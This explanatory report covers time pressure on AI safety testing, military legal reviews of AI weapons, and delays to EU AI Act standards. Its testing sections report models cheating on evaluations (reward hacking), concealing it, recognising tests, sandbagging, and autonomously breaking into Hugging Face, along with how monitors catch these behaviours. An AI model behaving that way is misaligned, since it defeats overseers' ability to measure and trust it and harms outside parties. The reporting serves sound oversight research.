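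Once the tasks are ready, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a task because of its scaffold, the software around it that lets it run programs and work in several steps. When METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, small changes to the scaffold raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. If testers run out of time at this stage, they may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when they have only failed to elicit it.

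Evaluators' staff time evidently limits safety testing, as does their access to models. In 2025 METR spent roughly one workday drawing out the abilities of each of several Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. It tested them after release and without the companies' involvement, so no launch date was forcing it to stop.

Testers also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's work, because a model sometimes raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the problem. METR calls this cheating or reward hacking, and confirmed 14 cases in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR counted those runs as failures, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

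Any change to the model can make testers repeat some of their work, and technical problems also slow them down. Brundage and colleagues note that updates during an evaluation can invalidate earlier results and that some bugs appear only after hours of running. Some companies also switch to a weaker version of the model without notice when their servers are overloaded.

### Which steps can automation shorten?

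Software can do the first reading of transcripts. METR used a monitor built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, to search the 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and people read those to find the 14 real cases. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models.

Automation also helps with red teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time for automated red teaming of GPT-5.6, equal to one chip running for about 80 years.

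Running the tasks can be quick too, if the company lets testers run many at once. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. If all 385 runs had used the full allowance, they would have needed about 12.3 billion tokens. If a company capped the testers' connection at 1 million tokens a minute, those runs would take 8.6 days, longer than several of the windows in the table. With a cap ten times higher, they would take less than one day. A company can therefore give its testers an extra week of working time by raising the cap, without moving the release date.

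Other steps depend on people. METR's staff had to judge whether the 27 flagged runs were cheating, and decided that 13 were not. The contractors who attempt new tasks cannot work faster just because a launch is near. Five days passed before METR had OpenAI's most important answers, and more computing power would not have brought them sooner.

Automated checks also make mistakes. METR used a monitor to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, and it might catch a smaller share of the kinds of sandbagging those examples didn't cover.

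### Models that cheat and models that recognise tests

METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not reliably measure its time horizon. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, if it discarded those runs. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and relied on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. More days of testing with the same tasks would not have shown which of the three estimates was right.

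Testers who study a model's behaviour have a harder problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell the difference even when it does not say so. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol referred to being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These percentages don't show whether the newer model recognises tests less often or recognises them just as often but mentions it less.

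In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such tests from real use.

OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing what it did, and shared the incidents. This partly reassured METR, because it suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR adds that traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

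The type of access therefore matters as well as the number of days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimum level of access at which testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, with little information and little time, and can give "no more than basic assurance". Testers with better access may still struggle to predict what happens after release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

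### Outside testers need the company's goodwill

Companies take part in outside testing voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Chan attributes the short testing windows and capped connections to this dependence. A tester who complains publicly about getting only three days might fear being denied access next time.

Companies have also controlled what testers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR understood the review as a check for trade secrets and changed no conclusions because of it, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety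 push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic has since given up any veto over the findings of the METR staff it now hosts.

METR accepts no payment for this work, so payment is a smaller worry in its case, but companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Testers also need company staff who will talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason, colleagues who fear dismissal may answer testers' questions more slowly or not at all.

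Testers sometimes speak up even though they depend on developers. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published Apollo's explanation in the system card. The refusal did not delay the release.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. Axios reported that the models acted autonomously. The harm occurred before launch, during testing meant to prevent it.

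Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Companies also use new models internally before they sell them. When METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become, it allowed for the possibility that the company was already using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release.

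The Hugging Face break-in supports Hobbhahn on harms that a model causes by its own actions. It is less relevant to misuse and ordinary mistakes, for which release still matters a great deal. A criminal outside the company cannot use a model that only the company's staff can reach, and a system cannot harm the hospital's patients before the hospital buys it.

If Hobbhahn is right about the first kind of harm, extra days of testing just before release would come too late, and testing in a poorly isolated environment could itself be dangerous. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. After its work on o3, METR said that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model. Chan expects earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring to help, but doubts that any of them can reliably contain a model much smarter than its testers.

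### When a rival releases first

Safety testing protects people only if the company keeps the safeguards that the results show are needed. Some companies have frameworks that let them relax those safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker protection.

In April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safety requirements in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released a model with comparable dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

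In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Rivals' actions, previously only a ground for an exception, now affect much more of the policy.

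Supporters of clauses that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release can argue that an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If a rival's model already helps people build a weapon, a careful company's safeguards stop few attackers and may drive away customers. But the rival's model may be less useful to attackers than it looks, or the rival may fix its safeguards a month later. The company judging these questions also profits if it decides to relax its safeguards. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release gives them all grounds to relax theirs.

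These clauses apply to safeguards, not to testing time. A company can cut its testers' time from three weeks to one without a rival's release to justify it, and neither clause requires the company to announce the cut.

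## Can legal review keep up with military AI?

Companies cut testing because a rival may release first. Armies have a stronger reason to hurry, because their rivals are trying to kill their soldiers. The main legal check on an army's new weapons is a review by its own government's lawyers.

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state first studies a weapon, although an early review can be brief. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews. Others may do so in secret, since governments usually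 keep the results confidential.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but review weapons anyway, as policy. Israel has called review the best way for a state to ensure that its means of warfare are lawful. Ronald Alcala of the US Military Academy writes in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) that the US government regards review as a best practice that helps it obey the law of war. He adds that the government denies that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whatever treaties they sign, requires review. Both governments can therefore change their procedures without breaking the protocol.

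Some lawyers think the two countries still have a duty to conduct reviews. Both have joined the Geneva Conventions, and Article 1 commits states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before use, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which also covers early development and every branch of international law. Goussac and Liivoja see an advantage in Article 1 for AI because it is not limited to new weapons or to the time before their use.

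### What does a review examine?

Buchan divides a review into three questions. Does Article 36 apply to the system? If it does, does a specific rule ban or restrict it, as treaties do with biological weapons and blinding lasers? If no specific rule applies, does a general one, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering? The reviewer considers the system's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

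With AI, it can be hard to tell whether Article 36 applies. The article covers weapons and "means of warfare", equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects an army's ability to attack. Buchan counts three Israeli programs as means of warfare: Lavender marks suspected militants as potential targets, Gospel marks buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes. People make the final decisions using information from the programs. Software that only maps terrain does not qualify.

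The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers would have to ask whether a program is an integral part of a weapon. An army might use software to pick out possible targets in drone footage, then have officers decide whether to attack them with a separate weapon. As Buchan reads the protocol, a state that has joined it must review that software, but the US might not.

Several of the most important rules depend on the situation. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A commander usually has to make these judgments on the spot. A reviewer can help by attaching conditions to the approval.

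Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it tells soldiers from civilians accurately in good conditions, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist of when commanders may use it. Buchan would also attach conditions to Where's Daddy?, because strikes on homes clearly endanger civilians. Commanders would have to estimate the civilian harm carefully before each strike.

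Reviewers need evidence to set such conditions, including records of how the developers trained the system, test results, computer models and technical specifications. The lawyers must understand this evidence well enough to judge it, though they do not have to be engineers. A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's or another state's. If the engineers cannot show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan says, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control. If no restriction is enough, the state cannot use the system lawfully.

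### Why is AI harder to review?

Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that fit badly with a legal review method designed for traditional weapons: its breadth, its constant updating, its unreliable test results and the role of industry.

Armies use AI for targeting, command, intelligence and much else, so a review may have to cover far more than weapons law. A surveillance system, for example, can raise privacy questions under human rights law. Whether an AI system is lawful also depends more on how an army uses it than on its design, so a simple yes or no is rarely useful.

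Lawyers normally review a weapon at one point in its development and assume it will stay the same afterwards. But companies increasingly sell military AI as a service, updating and retraining it while soldiers use it. Reviewers then have to decide which updates change the system enough to need another review.

Tests also predict the performance of AI less reliably than that of a shell or a missile. An artillery shell's accuracy on a test range is a reasonable guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but an AI model can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. An enemy can exploit this, and Buchan describes attacks in which somebody alters a school bus's appearance so that a system takes it for a military vehicle. Engineers often cannot explain why a model reaches its results, so a good test score may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement".

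The companies that build the systems hold much of the information that reviewers need. They may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability, and secrecy rules can also restrict access to it. Few reviewers have the technical training to fill the gaps themselves. The state still has the legal duty to review the systems, even when it lacks this information.

These problems can make each other worse. If a company updates a model every month, reviewers must rely on the company every month to tell them what has changed.

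### When does a retrained drone need a new review?

At a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that the other side's sensors no longer recognise them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, point out that armies may need to update the sensors' software in hours, and ask when an update requires a new legal review.

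Suppose the software runs on an attack drone, and engineers retrain it on pictures of tanks with tyres. The table shows how the answer differs between countries and experts, and its last column applies their tests to this drone.

| Whose test | When a changed weapon needs a new review | The retrained drone |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | When it is no longer the system or capability described in the request for review | Depends on the description |
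| Britain | When its use or capability changes in any way | Probably needs a review |
| Australia | Reviews of autonomous weapons continue throughout their service | Reviewed as part of that process |
| Buchan | When the change is material | Depends on the effect of retraining |
| Alcala | When its mission, purpose or performance changes substantially | Depends on test results |

The Army's test comes from its 2019 regulation, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*, which also covers goods bought off the shelf or for rapid fielding. If a review no longer matches the weapon, it loses its validity and the Army's lawyers in Washington must do another. If the original request described "a drone that recognises tanks", retraining the drone on tanks with tyres may not require a new review, since they are still tanks. If the request described a drone that mistakes no more than 2 in 100 civilian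 lorries for tanks, the retrained drone must also meet that limit.

Legal review might not keep up. A model that has learned to look for tyres could start to mistake lorries carrying tyres for tanks. If its error rate rose from 2% to 6%, a drone that sees 200 civilian lorries a day would mistake 12 of them for tanks instead of 4. The drone's expected effects would change even though its mission stayed the same, so there would be a strong argument for a new review under any of the tests in the table.

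Some changes are easier to classify. Buchan would not require a new review when engineers make an AI drone lighter to save fuel, but would require one when they modify defensive software to attack enemy networks. Retraining the drone to attack lorries as well as tanks would also need a new review, because it adds a new kind of target.

Retraining a drone on disguised tanks is harder to classify because a description of the update doesn't show whether it has made the drone more dangerous to civilians. Engineers have to test the new version to find out, so an army needs some of the evidence for a legal review before it can decide whether to hold one.

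### Is the central process too slow?

Army rules require a single office to issue a new review whenever soldiers substantially change a weapon. McKee and Colclough call this a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with the innovation seen in Ukraine.

The case for speed is strong if the enemy adapts quickly. Suppose it changes its disguise every 14 days, and engineers need two days to collect pictures and retrain the drone. If the review takes ten days, soldiers can use the update for only two days before the disguise changes again. If the review takes one day, they can use it for 11. Until the update arrives, the drones fail to recognise tanks that are firing at the soldiers. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so an army whose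 drones stop recognising targets loses a major part of its strength. Delay can also harm civilians if the update would have made the drone better at telling them from soldiers.

But McKee and Colclough do not say how long the Army's reviews take, and some evidence suggests they can be quick. Alcala quotes W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the Army from 1979 to 2003 and knew of no backlog. In urgent cases, if the lawyers had already reviewed the weapon, they gave a spoken opinion and followed it with a written one in a day or two. Parks was describing his own office, at a time when few weapons contained software that learned from data. A lawyer who can give a spoken opinion on a redesigned bullet from a drawing and a few test results would have little evidence for an opinion on a retrained model that nobody had tested.

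In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set a deadline for legal reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Lawyers should generally complete required reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. A company that is slow to supply test data can therefore still delay approval. The Pentagon did not publish the length of earlier reviews, so the deadline alone does not show how much time the lawyers have lost.

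Other parts of the order may put more pressure on officials. Any refusal to allow a counter-drone system must include a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) adds that commanders must record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a counter-drone task force. These rules could expose officials who block needed equipment for no good reason, but they also give cautious officials a motive to approve systems that still need work.

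### New AI models within 30 days

Hegseth had already made speed a general aim in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department. In it he describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

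The memo directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the armed forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. This will be a main criterion when the Pentagon buys models. Unless a company gives military testers early access, they will have at most 30 days to examine a new model, in addition to any testing the company did before release.

Much of this AI will do office work, which needs no weapons review. But one of the memo's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. If an agent becomes an integral part of a weapon system, replacing its model every few months raises the same question as retraining the drone. Replacing the model may change the system more than retraining would, since a new model can differ from the old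 one in ways that its user did not ask for.

The department will also rank AI projects by speed and impact and report the results monthly to its second-highest official. Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well, but the memo sets no comparable target for the number of faults testers find or for mistakes in the field.

### Could the Pentagon waive a weapons review?

The memo created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by an act of Congress. The US reviews weapons under the Pentagon's own rules. One directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and another requires an authorised lawyer to do it. Read literally, the memo would let the board waive both.

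The memo doesn't settle whether Hegseth intended this, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The memo never mentions weapons review, and it asks for AI that the department can put to any "lawful" use. Waiving a review would not make an unlawful weapon lawful. If Goussac and Liivoja are right about Article 1, the United States would also break a treaty by using an AI weapon that nobody had checked. In his September order on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth kept legal review and gave it a deadline. However, the memo's list of barriers ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could include a slow review.

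A board could weaken legal review without changing the review itself. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the barriers to remove, and legal reviewers rely on test results. If the board waived a test that no statute required, the lawyers would still have to give an opinion, but with less evidence. They could refuse approval or add strict conditions, but officials who want the weapon quickly would have reason to object.

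The US has a separate check on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy defence secretary can waive most of this review for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told the publication in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers.

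This check may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage describing future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If it did adopt such systems, reviewers could no longer make a weapon acceptable simply by requiring direct human control.

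Congress could protect review from the board by requiring it in a statute. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

### Fewer testers and a supplier's limits

The Pentagon had reduced its testing staff before the memo. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

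The Army, Navy and Air Force kept their own testers, so the cuts did not end military testing, and they do not prove that any particular AI weapon was tested less. But those testers work for the services that want the weapons, while the central office was independent of the services. Losing independent testers matters more to a lawyer reviewing an AI weapon than to one reviewing a rifle, because the lawyer cannot examine the AI model directly.

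The memo also removed a possible check by suppliers on military AI. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, and said the department must use models without supplier policies that restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

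The Pentagon argued that it had no plans for either use, that the law already limited what it could do, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. That has force, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. But a weapons review should examine Amodei's concern about reliability anyway. If a model cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a weapon that depends on it may be unlawful in many situations. The company knows more about the model's weaknesses than the state's lawyers do, but under an "any lawful use" contract the lawyers alone would decide whether those weaknesses rule out a use. The company could still tell them what it knows, but could not enforce its own limit.

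### How could armies review faster?

Legal reviews could begin earlier. Goussac and Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), argue that states should deliberately build legal reviews into fast procurement, as one input to officials' decisions throughout development. If lawyers work with the development team from the design stage, they can request the tests they will need and find legal problems while engineers can still fix them cheaply. McKee and Colclough suggest that a brigade's own lawyer could draft a review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the central office could complete the review after the Army buys it.

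They also propose that the central office review a basic system once and let lawyers in the war zone check later modifications. For the tank-spotting drone, the central office might approve in advance any retraining on new pictures of tanks, provided that the drone attacks no new kinds of target and mistakes no more than 2 in 100 civilian lorries for tanks. Engineers could run a prepared test on each new version in hours. A version that passed could fly the same day, but one that mistook 6 in 100 lorries for tanks would go to the central office. The advance approval would also settle what counts as a new weapon before soldiers are under fire.

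Alcala would give lawyers in the field a smaller role, deciding only whether a modification needs a full national review. Buchan doubts that they could handle complex AI, because they may lack both the technical knowledge and access to the engineers who have it. Buchan also thinks applying the full range of international law may require a team of specialists away from the battlefield. Advance approval partly answers these objections, because the specialists set the limits and the lawyer in the field only checks the results against them.

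That check would need good records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction requires teams that develop software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and to get human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If armies kept similar records for every retrained weapon, a reviewer could see what had changed since the last approval.

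Prepared tests are weaker in war because the enemy can respond to them. An enemy that knows drones learn from fresh battlefield pictures could put tyres on civilian lorries as well as on tanks. A test prepared before the trick appeared would contain no such lorries, so the retrained drone could pass it and still attack them. Engineers would have to keep adding new cases to the test, and this would use up some of the time that advance approval saves. The lawyers could also set an expiry date on each approval, so that a drone that passed in March could not keep flying in June based on the same test.

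## Why do standards and treaties arrive late?

A weapons review applies existing law, but for much of AI, someone still has to write the detailed rules before anyone can check a system against them. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are late mainly because engineers have not finished the details, so the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but still have no treaty, mainly because they disagree about whether they want one.

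### Why a credit-scoring firm wants a standard

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, but it sets no error rate and no way of measuring one. Suppose a firm sells software to a bank for scoring loan applicants. The firm assesses its own product, so it must choose a test, decide what result is good enough and hope that an inspector later agrees. A competitor could choose an easier test and pass a worse product.

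A harmonised standard would give both firms the same test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagreed would have to prove its case.

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to draft these standards, and lists the legal requirements they should cover. For AI, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee called JTC 21 then writes the drafts. Its members come from companies, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers.

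EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to get through most of this process so far. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its checks, records and responsibilities. The dates below come from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and the announcement in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
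|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards | May 2023 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 writes the text | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and send comments | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the revised text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC publish the standard | July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal | Still to come at publication |

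Firms get the legal benefit of a standard only after the last step. CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but a firm that adopted it on the day of publication gained no legal presumption that it complied with the Act, because the Commission had not yet reviewed it.

### Thirty-eight months for the first standard

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the engineers writing them started before lawmakers had settled the requirements. The engineers also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, because the Commission concluded that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

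CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Slides in the register of the Council of the EU projected delivery in the second half of 2026. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met the new deadline, firms would have had almost no time to read the standards before they had to comply.

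In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of its active experts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Small groups usually write faster, but fewer people can debate the text before it goes out for comment.

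That target now looks hard to meet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports where the drafts stood on 10 July 2026. Those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public enquiry, with the last enquiry due to close on 20 August. JTC 21 was working through the comments on a draft about computer vision. The drafts on bias and data quality, which matter most to a credit-scoring firm, had gone to the Commission, and their public enquiry was not expected to begin until September.

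EN 18286 is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps could take. Its enquiry lasted 12 weeks, the vote closed 20 weeks later, and publication followed seven weeks after that. If the data-quality draft went out for enquiry on 1 September 2026 and moved at the same speed, it would be published around 1 June 2027. The duties for credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027, which would leave six months for the Commission's review and the firm's changes to its software. The measures of October 2025 may shorten the process, but a draft that attracts many objections would take longer.

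### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It explained that standards and guidance were missing and that member states were late in choosing the authorities and inspection bodies that would enforce the rules. It was responsible for some of these delays. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed.

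The European Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of member states followed on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring would have begun. It postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original schedule.

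Even without standards, the credit-scoring firm could have shown in some other way that it met the requirements, so the original date was still possible. But European Union lawmakers judged, in recital 40 of the regulation's preamble, that keeping the date without standards, guidance and national authorities in place would raise firms' costs more than was justified. Someone more worried about wrongly refused loans could have judged differently.

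The delay also exempts some products from the duties for longer than 16 months. If a firm has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A scoring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment. AI products change often, which limits the effect, but the exemption gives firms a reason not to improve old systems.

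The new dates are fixed. Lawmakers told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time but did not make the duties depend on the standards being finished. If the data-quality standard is late again, firms will have to comply without it or ask for another postponement.

### Sensible order or a win for lobbyists?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who presented the package, denied that the EU was backing down. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, she says the aim is to have standards and guidelines in place before the duties apply. The timing supports her, since CEN and CENELEC had missed their first deadline seven months before the Commission proposed the delay. A law that takes effect before it is clear how to comply would mostly benefit firms with large legal departments.

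A member of JTC 21 makes a similar case in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian article whose title calls the delay a gift that firms should not waste. The author says the requirements have not changed and the standards will make compliance clearer, not easier. But the article also describes compliance teams putting away their plans because of the delay, and clients asking whether to cancel training.

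The other explanation is that Brussels delayed the rules because industry asked it to. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules since the Act's adoption, and that Washington had also raised concerns. These reports show that companies wanted a delay, but not that they caused it, since the standards would have been late anyway.

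The rest of the regulation includes changes that late standards cannot explain. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support it. Lawmakers justified some of the other simplifications by the need to "enhance competitiveness and innovation". They did not side with industry on everything, however. The law firm Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council rejected a Commission proposal that would have let providers skip registration when they judged their own systems not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council also added a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent.

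So the postponement seems to be mostly a matter of sequence, with some real deregulation attached. But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has only gained time.

Industry can also influence the standards from inside, because company experts sit on JTC 21, the committee that writes them. Some of their employers benefit when the duties start later, but also want the legal certainty that a standard brings. Outsiders have trouble judging how these interests balance. A complainant preparing a report on the process questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards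 for AI* (2026). On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent.

### A rule that lets one state say no

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States have added protocols to it on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would be consistent with this practice.

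The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. By September 2026, 70 parties supported opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That 55% would win a majority vote but is not enough under consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of repeatedly using the rule to block negotiations.

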